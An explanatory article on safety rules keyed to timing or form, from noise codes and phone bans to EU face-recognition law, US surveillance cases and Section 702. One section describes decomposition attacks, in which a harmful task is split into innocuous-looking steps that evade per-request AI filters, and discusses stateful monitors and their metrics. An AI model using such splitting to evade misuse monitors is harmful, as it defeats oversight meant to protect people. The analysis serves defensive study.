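# Safety rules about when or how a capability is used, and how splitting a task defeats them

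## Background: rules about timing, form and outcome

Safety rules for a technology often leave a capability legal but restrict its use, in three main ways. A *timing rule* permits or forbids a use based on when it happens, such as live or after the event. A *modality rule* does so based on the form of input or output, such as text, still image, video or voice. An *outcome rule* does so based on what the use achieves, regardless of the method. Lawmakers wrote rules of all three kinds long before artificial intelligence (AI). AI developers can write them too, for instance by training a model to refuse to name a stranger from a photograph. People can sometimes get around timing and modality rules by achieving the same result at another moment, in another form, or by splitting the job into steps that each look harmless.

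New York City's noise code includes a timing rule for building work. Builders can work on weekdays between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m., but they need a special permit outside those hours, however quiet the job. For music from shops and bars, the code sets an outcome rule, which limits the sound to 42 decibels inside any home that receives it. The code lets the owner choose how to meet that limit, for example with smaller speakers or a thicker wall.

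The British ban on using hand-held phones while driving is a modality rule. According to *Mobile phones*, a page from the UK government's THINK! road-safety campaign, a driver may not hold a phone to call, text, read a map or change a song, with a few exceptions such as emergency calls. Using a hands-free device is not a specific offence, but police can still prosecute drivers if it distracts them, so the law adds a looser test of outcome to its rule about form.

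### Why rule-makers choose timing and form

Timing and form are easy to state and check. In *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, the legal scholar Korobkin (2000) contrasted rules, which depend on a few "triggering facts", with standards, which require someone to apply a principle to the whole situation. A 65 mph speed limit depends on one fact, while a law against driving faster than is reasonable requires a judgment about weather, traffic and road. The speed limit takes more work to write, because lawmakers have to think through the cases beforehand, but it is easier to apply, and drivers know the limit in advance. Rules are therefore worth the extra work when the same question comes up repeatedly, as it often does for an AI service that handles millions of requests. Korobkin's analysis also implies that in a fast-moving field, where the right answer changes quickly, fixed rules go out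 of date and have to be rewritten.

An outcome rule can be just as clear-cut. Checking the 42-decibel limit takes only a sound meter in the neighbour's flat. For many kinds of AI misuse, though, no comparable instrument exists. A developer can easily tell whether a request includes a photograph, but usually cannot tell what the user will do with the answer. An outcome rule for AI misuse therefore tends to turn into a standard, where a person or another model must infer the user's purpose from little evidence.

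Rules about timing and form also leave legitimate uses open. American free-speech law requires this of limits on when, where and how people speak. Middle Tennessee State University's *Time, Place and Manner Restrictions* sets out the Supreme Court's 1989 test: a limit must be neutral about content, serve a significant government interest without sweeping too broadly, and leave "ample alternative channels" for the message. New York City failed the last condition in 1998, when it refused a permit for a mass rally in Harlem and offered Randall's Island instead, which had no bus service and hardly any residents. But when a rule is meant to prevent a result, leaving an alternative open gives people a way around it.

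Rules about timing and form often stand in for concerns about scale or immediacy, which are harder to write down. European law singles out live face recognition by police partly for "the immediacy of the impact", in the words of the European Commission's *Recital 32*. Any such rule will sometimes fail to match the concern behind it. The legal philosopher Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, described a rule as a generalisation that decision-makers follow even where it departs from its purpose. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, stands in for responsible driving. It is over-inclusive because it keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road, and under-inclusive because it lets reckless adults drive. Korobkin's example of under-inclusion is a ban on noise above 100 decibels after 10 p.m., which lets a selfish neighbour play music at 99 decibels next to an open window.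 The limit may even encourage people to make as much noise as it allows.

Phone bans give some idea of how much such a stand-in can achieve. *Effect of Using Mobile Phones on Driver's Control Behavior* reports that nearly 70 countries and regions restrict phone use while driving, and that most countries prohibit only hand-held calls. Yet THINK! warns that hands-free phones also slow drivers' reactions to hazards. It says texting slows reactions twice as much as drink-driving does when the phone is hands-free, and three times as much when it is hand-held. A ban on hand-held calls alone therefore covers the worse form of phone use but leaves another dangerous form legal.

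A rule about form may still help. Li, Pope and colleagues (2020), in *Cellphone laws and teens' calling while driving*, analysed survey answers from 65,044 teenage drivers in 14 US states. In states that banned all phone use by young drivers and also banned hand-held calls for everyone, teenagers were 19% less likely to report calling while driving than in states with neither ban. The researchers found no reduction where only the young-driver ban applied, after adjusting for age, sex, race and other factors. The survey question covered any call, hand-held or not, so teenagers simply switching to headsets cannot explain the difference. Other differences between the states might explain it, because no state changed its law during the study. But on this evidence, the hand-held ban reduced calling more than the ban on all phone use by young drivers, perhaps because a police officer can see a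 phone in a driver's hand.

Closing a gap in such a rule usually takes new legislation, because extending a rule seems to take more authority than narrowing it. Schauer illustrates the difference with a "No dogs allowed" sign. A restaurant narrows the rule if it admits a guide dog and extends it if it uses the sign to turn away a bear. In Britain, for example, a driver who had filmed a crash argued successfully in court that he had not been using his phone to communicate. The government then held a consultation and amended the regulations to cover holding and using the device for any reason, Auto Express reported.

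### Decomposition

*Decomposition* means splitting a task into steps that each look harmless and combining the results. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) defines it more strictly for AI services. The service must refuse the task when asked directly, and the attacker's own, weaker model must be unable to finish the task without the service. The weaker model must also be able to split the task into two or more requests, each of which a filter should allow if it sees that request alone. The attacker has to combine the answers to finish the task, because no single answer is enough. The definition excludes requests that an ordinary filter should have caught, so a successful attack is evidence against checking requests one by one, rather than evidence of a poor filter.

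A task can be split in three ways. One is to split it over time, by storing information now and analysing it later. In English courts, the *Criminal Justice Act 1925* bans sketching a judge, juror, witness or party in court with a view to publishing the sketch. *I drew Brand's courtroom sketch* (Costello, 2026) describes how the artist Elizabeth Cook works under this ban. She watches, jots down reminders such as "eyes closed, a small frown", then leaves the courtroom and draws from memory, taking 20 to 30 minutes per face. The ban succeeds if its purpose is to stop people drawing in the courtroom, but it would fail if the purpose were to keep defendants' faces out of the news. Archived camera footage can also be analysed later, and it preserves much more detail than an artist can remember.

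Another way to evade a rule is to split a request across forms of input. Suppose a quiz website blocks any typed question about France. A player uploads a picture of the French flag and types, "What is the capital of this country?" The text filter allows the question because it doesn't mention France, and the image filter allows the picture because it shows only a flag.

The remaining route is to split the task across messages, sessions, accounts or agents. A *session* is one conversation or agent run, and the model does not carry its contents into the next. An *account* is a user's identity on a service, and one person may have several. An *agent* is an AI model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, often with little supervision. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes sub-requests that reach different tools and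 agents over a long series of messages, so that no tool or agent has the broader context.

A task can be split into just a few steps. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) presents a test set of 253 harmful tasks for agents and an automated method that splits each task into three to nine steps, with an average of six. The method aims to keep any one step from containing both the capability and the specific details that make the whole task harmful. To test this, the researchers showed every step to three safety filters without the original task or the neighbouring steps, and checked a random sample of 150 steps against human judgment.

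### A worked example: ten salaries

The same problem arose much earlier in database privacy, where the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a company lets its staff query the payroll database only for group totals. The aim, which *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) states in general terms, is to release a statistic such as the average salary without letting anyone infer what a particular person earns.

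A curious colleague asks for the total salary of all ten people in a department and gets 520,000. The next question is the total for nine of them, everyone except Maria, and the answer is 455,000. Then

520,000 − 455,000 = 65,000,

which is Maria's salary. Both questions were about groups, and both answers were within the rules.

Setting a minimum group size does not solve the problem. If the database refuses any question about fewer than five people, or even fewer than eight, the questions about ten and nine people are both still allowed, and the subtraction works as before. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) states the general point that if both groups are above the threshold, the difference between the two answers still exposes the individual. The exposure comes from combining the two questions, so a check that examines one question at a time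 cannot detect it. Theorists have proved versions of the same point for AI models.

The attacker doesn't need to name the victim. *Diffix-Birch* (2018), which describes a system for protecting such databases, gives the example of an analyst who knows that a computer science department employs only one woman. The analyst asks how many people earn each salary, once in a way that leaves her out and once in a way that can include her. The two sets of counts differ only at her salary. A salary can also be exposed without an attack. If the company published its payroll total every month, and Maria were the only person to join in April while everyone else's pay stayed the same, anyone who had kept the March figure could subtract it from the April figure to find her pay.

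Adding random noise to the answers helps only if the noise is designed for the whole series of questions. Suppose the database returns counts of people and adds −1, 0 or 1 to each, at random. A single answer is then unreliable, but if the noise is fresh each time, a user can repeat the question and average the answers. With the three values equally likely, the typical error falls from about 0.8 for a single answer to about 0.08 for the average of a hundred, so rounding that average almost always gives the true count.

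*Differential privacy* is the more careful version of this idea. It requires that adding or removing one person's data change the probability of any given answer by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where ε (epsilon) is a number the operator chooses. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, so one answer reveals very little about any one person. The privacy losses add up over many answers, so the operator has to track the total. Large technology companies and the Census Bureau have deployed the technique, according to NIST, the US standards institute.

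### Monitors and how to measure them

A monitor for a payroll database or an AI service can be stateless or stateful. A *stateless monitor* evaluates only the current request or session, so it would allow both of the colleague's questions. A *stateful monitor* keeps evidence from earlier requests and evaluates the requests together, so it could detect that the second group is the first group minus one person. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) studies the stateful design for AI agents.

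Memory may not be enough. If the colleague asks the first question and a friend asks the second from another account, the monitor also needs *linkage*, meaning evidence that several sessions or accounts belong to one actor. The monitor will also sometimes be wrong, because a payroll clerk might have a good reason to ask for both totals.

Three measures describe how well a monitor performs. *Recall* is the share of real misuse that it flags. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are real misuse. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless use that it flags. Suppose a service has 10,000 sessions, of which 100 are misuse, and a monitor flags 80 of those 100 along with 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its recall is 80% and its false-positive rate is 2%. Its precision is 80 out of 278, or about 29%, so roughly seven in ten of the sessions it flags are harmless.

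Precision depends heavily on how rare misuse is. If only 10 of the 10,000 sessions were bad, the same monitor would raise about 208 flags, of which about 8 would be correct, a precision of about 4%. Recall on a test in which half the cases are harmful is therefore a poor guide to how many ordinary users a monitor will wrongly flag.

The last measure, *AUC* ("area under the curve"), is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC is useful for comparing monitors because it does not depend on where the operator sets the alarm threshold. It also does not depend on how common misuse is, so a monitor with a high AUC can still have poor precision when misuse is rare.

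When a task is split into steps, an agent often causes smaller harms several steps before it completes the task, as *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out. A monitor that flags the task only at the final step may get full credit for recall and still be too late to prevent any harm.

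## Live and later face recognition in European law

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, applies a timing rule to police use of face recognition. Police may not compare faces in a street with a database as people walk past, unless one of three narrow exceptions applies, but they may generally make the same comparison from a recording the next day. Both activities are *remote biometric identification*, identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily data with a database. The Act calls it "real-time" if it happens without significant delay, and "post" if it happens later on recorded material.

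The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which date from February 2025 and do not bind the courts, use the metro to explain what counts as remote. A ceiling camera that scans passengers is remote, but a ticket gate that passengers deliberately approach to have their faces read is not. An airport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo also falls outside the definition, because it only checks that the traveller is who they claim to be.

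### The ban on live identification

Article 5(1)(h) of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It bans an activity only if five conditions all hold: the system performs remote biometric identification, someone actually uses it, it works in real time, the place is open to the public, and the purpose is law enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that if any condition is missing, the Act treats the system as "high-risk", which means duties and paperwork instead of a ban.

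Many cases fall outside these conditions. A city may install cameras capable of live face recognition near places of worship, pharmacies and bars, because the ban covers use and not installation. Online spaces, prisons and border checkpoints do not count as "publicly accessible". A shopping mall that uses the technology to look for shoplifters on its own behalf does not breach Article 5(1)(h), but it would if the police had assigned it the task. Private operators must still obey data protection law, which is often stricter. The European Commission cites a Dutch supermarket that could not lawfully scan its customers' faces to prevent theft.

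The three exceptions to the timing rule depend on what the police are trying to achieve. Police may use live face recognition to search for missing persons and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it against a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to locate or identify a suspect in one of sixteen listed categories of crime, such as murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years under national law.

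The Commission's examples show that it reads that test narrowly. Police at a city festival cannot scan the crowd for anyone with an outstanding warrant, but they may be able to scan it for one wanted drug trafficker if they have his photograph and reason to believe he will attend. A watchlist at a football stadium fails the test if it mixes serious criminals with suspected burglars and "persons of possible interests", even though some people on it would qualify individually.

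Even when a use fits an exception, the police may identify people live only if the member state has passed a law allowing it for that purpose. They must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. A court or an independent authority must then approve each use, with limits on the place, the period and the people sought. In a justified emergency the police can start before getting approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. They may not take a decision that harms someone, such as an arrest, solely because of a match.

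If the court or authority refuses an emergency request, the police must stop at once and delete the data and results. The European Commission's *Recital 35*, a paragraph from the Act's preamble, exempts from deletion any input that the police acquired legally under another law. This exception could let police split a search over time. If the live system used the feed of a city camera that was already recording lawfully, the recording might survive the refusal, and the police could search it later under lighter rules. The guidelines are stricter in tone and require deletion of "all the collected images", but they do not discuss cameras used for both ordinary recording and live recognition.

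### What counts as a significant delay

People can try to get around a rule that separates "now" from "later" by waiting a little, and the drafters anticipated this. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 17*, a law firm's copy of another paragraph from the preamble, rules out circumventing the ban "by providing for minor delays". It describes real-time systems as working on "live" or "near-live" material. Post systems work on pictures or footage that existed before anyone used the system on the people in them, and identify those people only after a significant delay.

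The Act doesn't define a "significant" delay. As a rough test, the European Commission proposes that a delay is significant once the person has probably "left the place" where the camera captured them. Otherwise, it depends on the circumstances. The Commission adds that live and later identification increasingly run on the same devices, so they differ only in timing.

The clearest example in the guidelines is a concert. A system that screens visitors as they arrive is real-time. If the organisers film the arrivals and the police run the identification after the concert because of an incident inside, that is post identification. The case is harder when an officer secretly photographs someone with a phone and immediately submits the picture to a database. The guidelines say only that this may fall under the ban "depending on the circumstances". A still photograph can therefore be used for real-time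 identification, just as a video feed can.

### The duties for later searches

Article 26(10), which the European Commission publishes on its website as *Article 26*, covers later searches that target a person suspected or convicted of a crime. The police must request authorisation beforehand, or without undue delay and within 48 hours. Each use must be limited to what is strictly necessary to investigate a specific offence. If authorisation is refused, the police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

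That resembles the live regime but is looser in several ways. Article 26(10) has no list of serious crimes and no four-year threshold, so an investigation of a petty theft can qualify. The police can search before asking for approval even when there is no emergency. Both regimes let an administrative authority give approval if its decisions are binding and open to review by a court, but only the live rules require that authority to be independent.

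The largest difference is that the police need no authorisation under Article 26(10) when they use the system for the "initial identification of a potential suspect", as long as they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. A detective with a clear picture of an unknown burglar can therefore run it through a database to get a name. Yet that first match may be the most consequential step of the investigation for the person in the picture, and a false match does the most harm at this stage.

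In every case, Article 26(10) forbids police from using later face recognition in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a threat of crime or a specific missing person. It also repeats the rule against harmful decisions based solely on a match. Police must record every use in the case file and report on their use each year.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this group of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to problems with late technical standards and late national authorities. It also gives a police force until 2 August 2030 to comply if the system it uses is on the market or in service before December 2027 and the design does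 not change significantly. This grace period applies to the system's model rather than the individual copy, so it also covers new copies of an old model.

As of December 2026, the ban on live use is fully in force, and penalties have been available since August 2025. The Act's specific duties for later searches under Article 26(10), including the 48-hour deadline and annual reports, do not yet apply. Later searches are already subject to national law and the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, the data protection law for police, which allows police to process biometric data to identify someone only where strictly necessary.

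### The same face at three moments

Suppose a camera films a town square, and the police suspect a man of several burglaries. Their database has his photograph from an earlier arrest. At noon he walks across the square. In what follows, only the time when the police search for his face changes.

If the police search at once, they break the law. Burglary is not on the list of crimes, so no judge could authorise the search, even for one particular man. In its guidelines, the Commission discusses an almost identical case, with a described suspect, a defined neighbourhood and a single weekend, and concludes that the ban applies. If the police suspected the man of murder, a search could be legal, but only with authorisation and in a country whose law permits it.

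If officers search after ten minutes, it is uncertain whether the search is "real-time" or "post". By the Commission's test, the delay is probably significant if people usually cross the square in two minutes, because the man has probably left. It probably isn't significant if he has sat down at a café there. A ten-minute delay could therefore make a search "post" in a metro corridor but leave it "real-time" in a stadium where the crowd stays for two hours. It is also unclear how far "the place" extends. A man who left the square ten minutes ago may be in the next street, where officers could still catch him, and quick intervention is one of the things that distinguish live use from later use.

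The reason for the delay may matter too. An officer might look at ten-minute-old footage because a witness has only just come forward, or a police force might program its system to hold every image for ten minutes before searching it. Recital 17 seems aimed at the second case, but the Commission's test depends on where the person is, not on why the police waited. A system with a built-in lag could also search the footage continuously and follow someone around town, ten minutes behind. If someone brought a case, Recital 17 would give a court good grounds to call this real-time use.

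If the police wait a day before searching, the live ban no longer applies. Once the duties in Article 26(10) take effect, whether the police need authorisation will depend on what they want to know. The exemption for first identification is likely to cover them if they have footage of an unknown burglar and want a name. If they already know the man and want to trace his movements through a week of recordings, they will have to request authorisation within 48 hours. At present the Act doesn't require authorisation for either search, and the police need only comply with data protection and national law.

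### Is the line in the right place?

The main argument for stricter rules on live use is that officers may stop a person within minutes of a match. The preamble refers to the limited opportunities to check or correct a result in that time, and notes that error rates may differ by age, ethnicity, sex or disability. A detective comparing recorded images can ask a colleague for a second opinion, check an alibi or discard a poor match before police approach anyone. Live systems also let police track people as they move, and the European Commission warns that a feeling of constant surveillance could deter people from attending a demonstration.

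Critics object that the AI Act regulates later face recognition more lightly than live use, even though it is often just as intrusive. CDT Europe, a digital-rights organisation, calls the distinction arbitrary because police can stockpile images and search them later. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal member of the European Parliament, has also criticised it. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), a guide from a network of digital-rights groups, argues for national bans on both live and later use, in place of the Act's lighter procedural duties for later use.

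One of the Commission's own examples supports the critics. A protester organises a march without notifying the authorities, which in this hypothetical country is an offence punishable by up to six months in prison. Live face recognition would be illegal because the offence falls well below the four-year threshold. But the police later compare footage from street and metro cameras with photographs on social media, and the Commission concludes that the AI Act does not prohibit this. The protester loses anonymity either way, and fear of being identified a week later could keep people at home as effectively as fear of being identified during the march.

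The Commission does doubt whether such a search would be lawful under other rules. It based the example on *Glukhin v Russia*, a 2023 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights about a man who had staged a peaceful solo protest in the Moscow metro. The court found both live and retrospective face recognition disproportionate in his case because he had posed no risk to public order or transport safety. The deciding factors were the seriousness of the offence and the danger to the public. The AI Act applies similar reasoning strictly to live searches but loosely to later ones.

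Later searches can also reveal more than live ones. A live system finds people where they are now, while an archive lets police trace weeks of people's past movements, as far as storage limits allow, and see who visited a clinic or attended a meeting before anyone suspected them. Later searches give police more time to check a match, but this helps only if they use it. The AI Act's rule against acting solely on a match from a later search does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

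Other scholars think the live ban is a mistake, or at least that a complete ban would be. Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light* recounts that the European Parliament voted for a full ban on real-time use in June 2023, but the final deal that December departed from it. Asress Gikay, a legal scholar at Brunel University of London, opposes a complete ban and has argued for regulating live use incrementally, tightening the rules as evidence about its harms and benefits comes in. The Act's exceptions partly match this position. Live use seems justified when police are looking for a kidnapped child, for example, because a later search might find the child in the footage only after they had left the station.

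EDRi sees the same exceptions as a danger. It argued in 2024 that no EU country had ever explicitly legalised live face recognition in public, and that the Act could become a template for doing so. Both views are compatible with thinking that timing is a poor measure of harm. The speed of live use justifies extra checks before an officer acts on a match, but it does not explain why the seriousness of the crime should matter so much more for live use than for a search the next day.

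### Stricter national laws

Member states can close some of the gap. The Act lets them pass stricter laws on both kinds of search, and if a state passes no law allowing exceptions for live use, the ban there has none. A state could also allow live use only to search for missing persons, or remove some crimes from the list. The Future of Privacy Forum expects practice to differ between countries, because each chooses its own exceptions, crimes and approving authority.

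Early moves toward stricter rules were mostly political. Before the Act was adopted, Austria's government said the exceptions to the live ban were "too far-reaching", and the German parliament held a hearing on a full national ban, according to EDRi. Neither changed the law. EDRi also suggested smaller changes, such as raising the four-year threshold to six years or removing the emergency route that lets police start without approval.

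EDRi went further and argued that later searches were in effect banned until a country had updated its laws to meet the Act's conditions. That reading looks doubtful, because Article 5 explicitly requires a national law before live use, and Article 26(10) has no such clause for later searches. The Commission's guidelines also treat later searches as permitted in principle, and they mention an existing French criminal-records database, created by a 2012 decree, as an example of the kind of system police might search.

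### The United Kingdom

The AI Act does not apply to British police, who use live and retrospective face recognition under general policing powers, subject to data protection, human rights and equality law. In the leading case, decided in 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had acted unlawfully when it scanned crowds live in Cardiff, because its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The court did not object to live scanning itself. Police forces responded with more detailed policies, and live use grew.

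British police can therefore scan a crowd against a broad list of wanted people without any information that one of them will be there, which the Commission's stadium example rules out for police in the EU. The Guardian and Liberty Investigates, a journalism unit, reported that police forces scanned nearly 4.7 million faces with live cameras in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023. Over the same period, retrospective searches of the Police National Database, which holds millions of custody photographs, rose from 138,720 to 252,798. The totals measure different things, because most people a live camera scans are passers-by, while each retrospective search starts from a picture an officer chose to submit.

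EDRi cites early London trials in which only about 19% of live matches were correct. The Metropolitan Police has since reported ten false alerts out of 2,077 in the year to September 2025, after scanning more than three million faces. On the force's own count, about 99.5% of alerts were correct. If live systems now make so few mistakes, the lack of time to check matches is a weaker reason for a special rule than it was when the EU drafted the Act, although accuracy doesn't address the objection about constant surveillance.

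In December 2025 the British government opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework for police face recognition, covering retrospective as well as live searches.

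## Collecting data now and analysing it later

Someone can capture data for one purpose, store it, and later use a new tool or ask a new question to get a result that nobody could have obtained at the time of capture. Police do this when they search yesterday's footage for a face, which is "post" identification under the AI Act. A company does it when it saves a rival model's answers to train its own model.

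Suppose a hospital car park photographs number plates to bill drivers and keeps the records for a year in case of disputes. Each record holds a plate, an arrival time and a departure time, which at first reveal little beyond the parking fee. Six months later, an insurer obtains the archive and finds that one car came every Tuesday morning for six weeks. The hospital's website lists a cancer clinic at that time, so the insurer could infer that the driver may be a patient. A privacy officer who inspected the first photograph would have found nothing wrong, because the pattern only emerged with later visits. A rule applied at capture can limit where the camera points or how sharp the picture is, but it cannot account for records and software that do not exist yet.

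The archive also becomes more revealing as analysis gets cheaper, even if nobody adds to it. If a clerk paid $20 an hour needs an hour to trace one car, tracing all 50,000 cars in the archive would cost $1 million, so people would pay to trace a particular driver only if they had a strong interest in that driver. If software can trace a car for two cents, tracing them all costs $1,000, and the operator might do it just to see what turns up.

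### The Baltimore planes

Baltimore tried limiting data collection in 2020, when planes photographed the city for six months so that contractors could trace people and vehicles to and from serious crimes. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, described the program in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). The cameras took one image per second, each showing about 32 square miles. They covered around 90% of the city for an estimated twelve hours a day, weather permitting.

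The contract limited the cameras to daylight and to a resolution at which a person or car appeared as a single pixel, although the technology could do more. It also had a timing rule that was roughly the reverse of the AI Act's. Analysts could support the police live only in an emergency and at the police commissioner's written request. Otherwise they worked from stored images, which the contractor was supposed to keep for 45 days.

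The trial judge thought these limits made the programme acceptable, because it showed only anonymous dots and lost them every evening. The appeals court disagreed. Most people sleep at home, so an analyst could follow a dot to a house in the evening and pick it up there the next morning. The contract also provided for linking the images with the city's street cameras and licence plate readers. The plaintiffs, a group of community advocates, had submitted a study of phone records from about 1.5 million people, in which four random points singled out 95% of them. Police have other records that can put a name to a trace once it has been singled out.

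In June 2021 the full court ruled 8–7 for the plaintiffs, as ABA Journal's *Spy plane surveillance violates Fourth Amendment, en banc appeals court rules* reported. The majority held that "accessing its data is a search" under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and that police needed a warrant. The planes had stopped flying eight months earlier, and the city argued that this had ended the dispute. The court replied that the police still held 14.2% of the imagery and could look at it whenever they liked, and that an order against accessing the files would not require the police to destroy them. The ruling therefore concerned the later use of the images, which the contract had treated as the safer use.

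### When lawful observations add up

The Baltimore decision relied on the *mosaic theory*, the idea that individually lawful observations can together amount to a search. It comes from *United States v. Maynard* (2010), in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. The federal appeals court in Washington reasoned that a stranger might see any one of the trips, but nobody sees all of them. In the court's example, one visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but a visit to a baby-supply shop a few weeks later suggests that she is pregnant.

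The Supreme Court decided the case, *United States v. Jones* (2012), on the narrow ground that police had physically attached the device to the car. But in separate concurring opinions, five justices agreed that long-term GPS monitoring intrudes on reasonable expectations of privacy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a majority applied that reasoning to phone location records and held that police had conducted a search by obtaining seven days of them. Following someone for a long time used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", so people could reasonably expect that nobody had done it. Phone companies' records remove that protection for everyone, and police can wait until after the event to choose whom to follow.

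The legal scholar Orin Kerr set out the best-known objection in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). Courts had traditionally judged each police step separately, much as a stateless monitor judges each request. If lawful steps can add up to a search, a court has to say how many it takes. Kerr saw no workable way to do that and wanted courts to reject the theory. If police tracked a car for a week, filmed its owner's front door for a month and bought a year of loyalty-card records, a judge would have to decide which of these to count together, and whether it matters if different agencies were responsible. An officer on the tenth day of tracking would have to guess whether an eleventh day would make the whole operation illegal.

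The cases up to 2021 support Kerr on this point. Justice Alito's concurrence in *Jones* concluded that four weeks of tracking was a search without saying when it became one, and the *Carpenter* majority declined to rule on periods shorter than seven days. In the Baltimore case, the trial judge accused the plaintiffs of lumping separate police activities together into one search. The Fourth Circuit answered that the search happened at one identifiable moment, when police accessed the aerial data. That access needed a warrant because of what police could work out by combining the data with other records. Under this ruling, an officer can know when the rule applies, but a judge must still decide which databases are revealing enough to require a warrant.

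In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), the Supreme Court removed the time threshold for phone location data. A man had robbed a credit union in Virginia in May 2019, and 25 days later police obtained a *geofence warrant*, which orders a company to hand over data on every phone near a given place at a given time. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. Police narrowed the list to nine and received two hours of movements for each, then chose three and received their names, including Okello Chatrie's.

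The government argued that obtaining two hours of data was too small an intrusion to count as a search. Justice Kagan's majority opinion rejected this, because the Fourth Amendment has never applied only when an intrusion "goes too far". A short extract can also be revealing when police choose it from a database that covers everyone all the time. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that *Carpenter* concerned days or months of records, while the central question in *Chatrie* was about a few hours.

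Five justices joined the opinion, a sixth agreed with the result on other grounds, and three dissented. The Court did not decide whether this warrant was valid. It sent that question back to the appeals court, which must consider whether the police had sufficient grounds at each of the three stages. The appeals court can still let prosecutors use the evidence if officers relied on the warrant in good faith.

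*Chatrie* largely answers Kerr's objection for phone location records. It protects even a small extract, so police no longer have to count days or add extracts together. The problem remains for observations that are each lawful without a warrant, such as footage from a camera on one street corner.

### Rules on the query: Section 702

Another approach is to accept that the data exists and regulate each *query*, or search of the stored data. The main American dispute about this concerns Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets intelligence agencies require US communications companies to hand over the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

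Agencies may not target Americans when collecting messages. But if a target in Lisbon emails someone in Ohio, the agencies receive that email too. An FBI agent can later search the stored messages for the person in Ohio. The search needs only approval inside the FBI, whereas wiretapping that person directly would take a court order. The rule on collection therefore protects Americans much less once the messages are stored.

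FBI figures suggest that controls on queries can greatly reduce their number. The FBI ran 119,383 queries about Americans in 2022 and 5,518 in 2024, a fall of about 95%. Congress wrote the bureau's internal approval procedures into law in 2024. In 2025 the number of queries rose by about a third, to 7,413, though the Director of National Intelligence's office said it had "slightly increased". The counts do not measure how many queries were justified, and other changes may explain part of the fall.

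Civil liberties groups want agents to get a warrant or other court order before they read Americans' messages. Defenders of the present system object that agents often run queries early in an investigation, before they have enough evidence for a warrant. The AI Act similarly exempts the first identification of a suspect from authorisation. The warrant rule these groups propose would cover only Americans' messages, so agents could still query foreigners' messages as freely as before.

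Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued. A special court approves the programme a year at a time, and McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, explained that collection may continue until the current approval expires. It expires on 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore the law. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates opposed restoring it before the new Congress sits without major reforms. The warrant question was still unresolved at the start of December.

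### Bought data and the Anthropic dispute

US agencies also buy location and browsing records from data brokers, and those records come with far fewer controls. *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance*, by Bang and Gallagher, cites a 2022 report from the Director of National Intelligence's office. The report found that agencies regarded such data as "publicly available information", which they could acquire and analyse without a warrant. That position predates *Chatrie*, which concerned records that police forced a company to hand over.

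This practice became part of a dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the US Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life". In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that government analysis of bought data was legal but "was just never useful before the era of AI".

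Bang and Gallagher relay a New York Times report on where the talks broke down. Anthropic agreed to let the National Security Agency use its models on classified material collected under FISA, but refused to let the department use them on unclassified bulk commercial data about Americans. A law already governed the collection and querying of the classified material, while little law applied to the commercial data.

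Emil Michael, a Pentagon official involved in the talks, described the disagreement as one about collection. "They didn't want us to bulk collect public information on people," he said on a podcast quoted in The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*. If the records are already public, it is hard to see what a rule against collecting them would protect. Amodei objects to what happens after collection. In The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), computer scientist David Bader said that profiling millions of Americans from billions of data points had once been "computationally impractical". The civil liberties organisations ACLU and CDT, in a court filing (2026), supported Anthropic's efforts to keep limits on the use of AI for domestic surveillance.

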